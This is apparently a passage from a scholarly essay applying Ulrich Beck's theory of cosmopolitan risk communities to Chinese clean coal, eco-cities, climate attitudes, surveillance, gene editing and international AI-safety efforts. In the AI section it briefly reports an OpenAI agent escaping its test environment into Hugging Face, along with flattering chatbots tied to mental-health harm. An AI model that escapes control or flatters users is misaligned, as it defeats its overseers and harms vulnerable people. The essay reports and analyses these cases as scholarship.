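Tyfield studied the experts, officials and companies that develop alternatives to ordinary coal power. An earlier study, Tyfield and Urry's *Cosmopolitan China?*, drew on more than 70 interviews with people involved in low-carbon innovation. It found distinct evidence of cosmopolitanism in China, but called it "relatively fragile and an elite development".

In *The Coal Renaissance and Cosmopolitized Low-Carbon Societies*, a paper for Beck's Paris chair, Tyfield (2013) explained why new technology might need a risk community. Governments and companies must be certain that climate change demands a response. Investors will not pay for new technology unless they are certain about regulation, such as a high enough carbon price. Governments, in turn, need to know which technologies will succeed before they can design that regulation. Because each certainty depends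 on the others, people have to build confidence together before the evidence is settled. Someone who buys an electric car, for example, has to trust that it will get them home from work. Tyfield therefore argued that the problem of low-carbon transition is the problem of forming communities of climate risk.

The paper's example was "clean coal", which relies on carbon capture and storage (separating carbon dioxide from a plant's waste gases and storing it underground). By Tyfield's figures, China burned 47 per cent of the world's coal and might reach 53 per cent by 2030. Capture added roughly 25 to 40 per cent to the cost of a power plant. The world needed some 3,200 projects by mid-century, but companies and governments had announced only 74, and no full-size coal plant was using the technology. Tyfield thought a Chinese commitment could still make the technology viable everywhere, by attracting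 foreign investment and making Chinese and Western partners more equal.

Tyfield did not expect this community to be pleasant. Tyfield predicted a "liberalism 2.0", a political order that gives new freedoms to an educated, connected middle class and uses a stronger state to control everyone else. Professionals in China and the West would gain jobs, clean electricity and green products. Industrial workers, and people who could not afford electric cars or higher energy bills, would lose out, and the authorities would treat their protests as a threat to progress. Tyfield compared the result to Dickens's London and called the scenario preliminary and speculative. But it raises a possibility that Beck's argument neglects, that closer ties between countries could deepen the divisions within them.

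The forecast about coal has held up better than the one about carbon capture. The International Energy Agency put world coal use in 2025 at a record of about 8.85 billion tonnes, with China accounting for more than half. By the agency's count, the world's plants could capture just over 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in early 2025, while the energy sector was emitting nearly 38 billion. Tyfield had cited the view that China's only other route to fast cuts was to install renewable energy at an "incredible" rate, which is closer to what happened. China added more than 300 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, mostly without the international partnership on clean coal imagined in the paper.

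### Eco-cities

By 2016 Tyfield had turned against Beck's thesis of emancipatory catastrophism. *Realizing the Beckian Vision*, his tribute to Beck, bases its argument on China's "eco-cities", new towns that the state planned with Western architects and engineers as models of ecological living. If Beck was right, such projects should show growing concern about global risk. Their promoters certainly used the language of ecological concern, including Confucian phrases about harmony with nature.

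Most of the projects failed. Building never began on some, and most of those that were started stood abandoned, empty and fenced off. Others became luxury housing with some greenery. One in Tianjin, which China developed with Singapore, may have been an exception. Planners usually left local people out of the design.

Tyfield explained the pattern by asking who gained from it. Local governments depended on land sales for their income. Families with savings wanted property, preferably of a Western standard. Foreign engineering firms needed customers because business at home was slow. The Communist Party wanted growth and a return to what it saw as China's rightful place in the world. These groups were connected across borders, as Beck said they would be, mainly by money and power. Tyfield concluded that "cosmopolitanism" was one more thing for people to compete over, with winners and losers,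 rather than a goal towards which people everywhere were moving.

The essay is short and takes much of its evidence on the eco-cities from another scholar's article. Tyfield notes that the early end of Beck's project also cut this research short. The case shows that people can talk constantly about a planetary danger without changing how they build or whom they consult. But failed building projects cannot show what residents felt about the climate, and Beck never claimed that every green scheme would succeed. Tyfield did not dismiss Chinese efforts altogether, and a later chapter, *Will China deliver urban ‘Ecological Civilisation’?*, stresses the "exceptional dynamism" of Chinese innovation. Tyfield and Rodríguez (2022) were more pessimistic about cooperation between countries, writing that the world badly needed it and that the opposite was happening.

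### A survey in 125 countries

Beck's co-authors mostly studied officials, activists and experts. The best evidence on the wider public's views comes from outside the project. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. People in hotter and poorer countries were more willing to pay. Concern about the climate is not confined to a mobile elite, which supports Beck against one of the oldest objections to cosmopolitanism.

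Promising money in an interview is easier than paying it. The question also contained no reference to foreigners, so someone could say yes to protect their own children or coast. The survey measured individual attitudes, but a community in Beck's sense needs people who work together.

Andre and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their compatriots would give the 1 per cent. Most people were willing to contribute, but the average guess was 43 per cent, and people guessed too low in all 125 countries. This is the most interesting result for Beck's theory, because the awareness of distant others that he borrowed from Anderson was weak even within countries.

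## Applying the idea to the governance of technology, including AI

Long before he studied climate policy, Beck wrote about why the people who ran chemical plants and nuclear reactors so rarely had to answer for the damage. He explained this with two concepts, "organised irresponsibility" and "relations of definition", which also apply to other technologies.

### Who answers for a technology

Galantino's *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* traces the term "organised irresponsibility" to Beck's work on environmental risks in the 1980s. For example, ten factories might discharge the same solvent into a river, each within the limits of its permit, and a woman downstream might fall ill. A court asks her to show which factory's solvent harmed her, but she can't, because it all mixed in the water. Organised irresponsibility describes this situation, in which the law holds none of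 the factories liable for an illness they caused together. In his 2015 article, Beck added that people who suffer from the decisions behind such harm have no real way of taking part in them.

Relations of definition are the rules and institutions that determine what counts as a risk, what counts as proof and who must provide it. In the example, they put the burden of proof on the patient. If the law required each factory to prove its discharge harmless, the same facts could lead to the opposite verdict. According to *Beck, Ulrich, The Metamorphosis of the World*, a review from the British Society for Literature and Science, Beck makes the related point in his last book that nuclear risks become invisible when the same institutions produce and assess them.

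Current AI rules largely leave companies to define the risks. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that the scheme is voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement. Developers therefore don't have to prove to anyone that a model is safe. Tanner and colleagues don't mention Beck, but this is the kind of arrangement he described.

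### Why surveillance is hard to see

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was monitoring digital communications around the world. Beck responded in *The Digital Freedom Risk* by adding the loss of digital freedom to his list of global risks and calling it the most fragile of them.

Beck argued that people can hardly perceive the threat to digital freedom. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima happened at a known place and time, and they started public arguments about nuclear power. The corresponding catastrophe for digital freedom would be perfect surveillance of everyone, which could arrive without anybody noticing. Beck wrote, "The violation of our freedom does not hurt". The public learned of the danger only because one person inside the system spoke out.

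Beck's theory of community depends on images that make a danger visible and victims whom strangers can recognise, and surveillance offers few of either. Beck also had trouble finding anyone who would keep drawing attention to the subject. The democratic state was unlikely to do so because it was doing the monitoring. Users treated digital media almost as extra senses, and young people in particular did not seem afraid of being controlled. Beck thought courts, parliaments and data protection officers failed even when they worked properly, because their powers ended at the border.

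In a 2014 interview, EUROPP's *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck*, Beck described a competition between risks in which fear of terrorism had served to justify mass surveillance. He also objected to the NSA's defence that constitutional rights to privacy were basically for Americans, which excluded most of the people the agency watched.

Beck proposed a global human right to digital freedom and, more unusually, a legal duty of resistance at work, with a union for whistleblowers. He disliked the advice to encrypt one's messages because it left each person to face a shared problem alone. He still hoped that shock at violations of digital freedom would lead to global norms.

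Some norms did change, and an existing regional court proved more useful than Beck had predicted. In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. The case began with a complaint that one Austrian campaigner, Max Schrems, made after Snowden's disclosures.

### Gene editing

Ties across borders are much stronger in the life sciences. Mythen lists genetic technologies among the forces that Beck thought were remaking the world while people barely noticed. Before the climate project, Zhang's *The Cosmopolitanization of Science* (2012) examined how China governed stem cell research. Chinese biologists worked with foreign laboratories and published in foreign journals, so arguments about proper conduct crossed borders too.

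In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and the American national academies held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

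Zhang returned to the subject with Saheli Datta Burton in *The Elephant and the Dragon in Contemporary Life Sciences* (2022), a book on China and India that calls for "decolonising" the global governance of science. This matters for Beck's idea because people can hardly feel they belong to a community if others wrote its rules.

The scientists had anticipated the danger and agreed on a norm, as Beck would have hoped, but this did not stop the experiment. Chinese criminal law changed only after the twins were born. The twins were the people most exposed to the risk, and they could not have been members of the scientific community that spoke up for them.

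### Scholars who apply Beck to AI

Beck died almost eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and wrote nothing about systems of that kind, so other scholars have had to connect his ideas to them. *Risk Society and AI*, a position paper by Følstad and Brandtzaeg for a 2025 workshop, starts from a weakness in current regulation. Some harms come from the combined use of many AI systems, but researchers and regulators mostly judge one system at a time. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to assess the risk level of their own systems. If thousands of schools adopt different chatbots, each product could pass its assessment while students as a whole learn less.

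Følstad and Brandtzaeg see three similarities with Beck's risks: AI spreads across borders, its effects are hard to predict, and neither the people responsible nor the victims form a clearly defined group. They recommend assessing AI at the level of society and creating an open research commons, in which researchers share their questions, data and analyses with the public. They hope that the existential side of the danger will bring very different groups together, an idea they take from Beck's hope for a "cosmopolitan moment". (They also say that Beck did not address digital technology, which his essay on Snowden contradicts.)

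Openness can also create risks. Wouter Jong (2026), in *When vulnerability becomes an asset*, argues that cybersecurity breaks an old rule of safety work, that finding a weakness is the first step to removing it. An inspector who finds a crack in a bridge makes the bridge safer, but anyone can copy or sell knowledge of a software flaw and use it against every computer that runs the same program. AI speeds up the search for such flaws. Beck knew that harm could travel far from its source, but Jong thinks Beck could hardly have foreseen that weaknesses would circulate too. A community that shared everything it learned about AI's dangers might therefore help attackers. Følstad and Brandtzaeg's commons would need a rule about what to withhold and somebody with the authority to apply it.

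Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues, in *AI and cybersecurity*, studied how *WIRED* magazine covers the subject. They found that its articles present the risks as global but also contain a theme of "individualization", in which people have to deal with risk on their own. Beck similarly complained that encryption leaves individuals to deal with risk alone. One American technology magazine is weak evidence about public debate, but the finding suggests that people can be told a danger is global without being told that they might act on it together.

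*Systemic AI risks from catalyst to cataclysm* (2025), a talk on European law and the sociology of risk, gives a different account of how AI differs from Beck's cases. Older accounts attributed uncertainty to an unpredictable environment or to human ignorance. Its hypothesis is that with general-purpose AI, uncertainty also comes from what the systems themselves can do. If so, it is harder to say in advance who is exposed, and therefore who could belong to the risk community.

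Several groups already work on AI risk across borders. Their members don't describe themselves in Beck's terms, so how well they fit the six steps of his argument is a matter of interpretation.

### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The closest match to Beck's idea is probably the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started the series in October 2023. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the participants called for global action at their first meeting in Oxford, and recommended red lines for AI development in Beijing in 2024. Later that year, in Venice, they described AI safety as a "global public good". In Shanghai in 2025 they focused on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

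The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the main warning was that within a year, people with minimal technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities previously held only by states. The signatories asked states to coordinate against this and against the misuse of AI in biology.

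These scientists clearly meet two of Beck's conditions. They believe the danger crosses borders, and they have responded by trying to make a new beginning instead of with denial or fatalism. They have also worked together for two and a half years, meeting and drafting statements. Beck's point about media and images hardly applies, because many of them know the danger from their own research.

It is harder to say whether they feel for strangers. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists from East and West to meet as "members of the species Man" and warn of nuclear war. That language is cosmopolitan, but respect between colleagues who read each other's papers is easier to achieve than sympathy for strangers.

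The last step, from bonds to changed institutions, is the weakest. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua, describes the politics in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one. Xiao does not credit the scientists with this agreement. Experts are already discussing many of the technical issues, at IDAIS and elsewhere, and Xiao considers the main obstacles political. Chinese and American researchers are also getting fewer chances to meet. Xiao wants them to be able to disagree openly without worrying that taking part will make it harder to travel later.

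Xiao's best example of cooperation involved no dialogue. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Because the model was open source, people outside China could use it without forming any bond with its makers. Beck's term for this kind of entanglement, which nobody needs to intend, is cosmopolitization.

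### Public appeals

Public appeals can reach far more people than closed meetings. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed two Western-led appeals: an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Zeng also warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

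Two appeals in 2025 asked for more specific action. In September, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The call, which more than 200 prominent people had signed, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. In October, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

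That mixture of names fits Beck's claim that members of a risk community need not share a way of life. The signatories have heard of a danger, expect it to cross borders and want a new beginning. But signing takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to working with the other signatories. At the institutional level, Tanner and colleagues report no agreement on red lines from the international summits of summer 2026.

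Ordinary people can at least join appeals, while elsewhere others tend to speak for them. According to Tsinghua AIIG, a governance institute at Tsinghua University, US senator Bernie Sanders said at a meeting with Chinese and American scholars that citizens of both countries expected their governments to cooperate against potentially catastrophic AI risks. Sanders may well be right about public opinion, but a shared expectation does not show that citizens have acted together.

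### Expert panels

The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review of the science. According to MLex's *AI risks grow as mitigation solutions struggle to keep up, scientists say* (2026), more than 100 experts contributed to it, including Bengio, its chair. The February 2026 edition sorts the dangers into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and effects on society. Xiao proposes these categories as an agenda for the official talks between China and the United States, a modest sign that the report can influence how governments think.

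The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and Ressa, has 40 members from all five UN regions. They presented their first report in Geneva in July 2026, at a meeting open to all 193 member states. They found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence.

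Neither body is a cosmopolitan risk community, and neither aims to create one. Their experts work together across borders, but they were chosen to assess evidence, and the UN panel's restraint about policy keeps it out of the political struggle that Beck thought necessary. Their work is mainly relevant to the early steps of his argument, where people need a common account of the danger. It could also change the relations of definition, because a government without its own AI laboratories can now consult a source other than the companies and the two leading powers.

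Bengio's name appears in nearly all of these efforts, and Ressa's in two. The bonds may be strong, but they connect a small circle of people who are well placed to be heard. The people exposed to AI's risks are a different and much larger group, including hospital patients whose treatment stops because of a cyberattack and users of flattering chatbots, which the UN panel links to severe mental health harm. Expert panels do not offer them a say in decisions about AI. Oğuz Özgür criticises Beck's universal language in *Rethinking Risk Society from the Global South* for failing to explain how unequally people live with risk in former colonies and elsewhere. The same criticism applies to statements about AI and "humanity".

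### How far the comparison with climate change holds

Katzenstein (2025) compares climate change and AI in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people cannot steer either from outside, because their actions change the climate and the technology, which then change them. Both also involve deep uncertainty that better forecasts cannot remove. By Beck's own criteria, the two are also alike because AI can harm people far from where it was built, and those who make the decisions are mostly not those who bear the consequences. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so people everywhere else have to live with what companies and officials in two countries decide.

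Billions of people add to climate change, but only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, so it is much easier to identify who made a given decision about AI. Følstad and Brandtzaeg are right that responsibility becomes less clear later, when thousands of firms build products on those models. But having so few producers also makes regulation easier, and two governments could accomplish a great deal without any community among the people exposed to the risks.

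In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong 2025), Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, contrasts AI with climate change more sharply. Climate scientists have measurable indicators and an increasingly solid consensus, while AI experts cannot agree whether the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. States and companies therefore compete to define the risk in ways that favour themselves. Dong writes that Americans stress existential danger from frontier models, Europeans stress ethics, and China calls safety a global public good.

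Dong is describing relations of definition, though without mentioning Beck. Part of the description has dated, since the American representative in Geneva in July 2026 emphasised adoption and economic growth. The dispute continues, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk in *AI going rogue?*. The disagreement is a serious problem for Beck's argument, which relies on a common account of causes and blame. Dong is less concerned about it and recommends that countries try different systems of governance and learn from each other.

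Rivalry between states makes even that difficult. Xiao argues, much as Beck did, that cross-border risks give each government a selfish reason to cooperate. But a government that fears its rival will gain a decisive lead in AI also has a selfish reason to develop the technology quickly. By the summer of 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

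Cities cannot easily offer a way around the rivalry over AI, though Beck hoped they would do so for the climate. A city can refuse a data centre or decide what software its schools use, but it has no say in how a company in California trains a model. Beck's account of joint work depends on local coalitions, and these would have much less to do on AI than on climate.

The benefits of AI complicate matters further, because people who want AI want the thing that may harm them. With coal, people want the electricity, which they can also get from the sun or the wind. Many governments want AI despite the risk. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.
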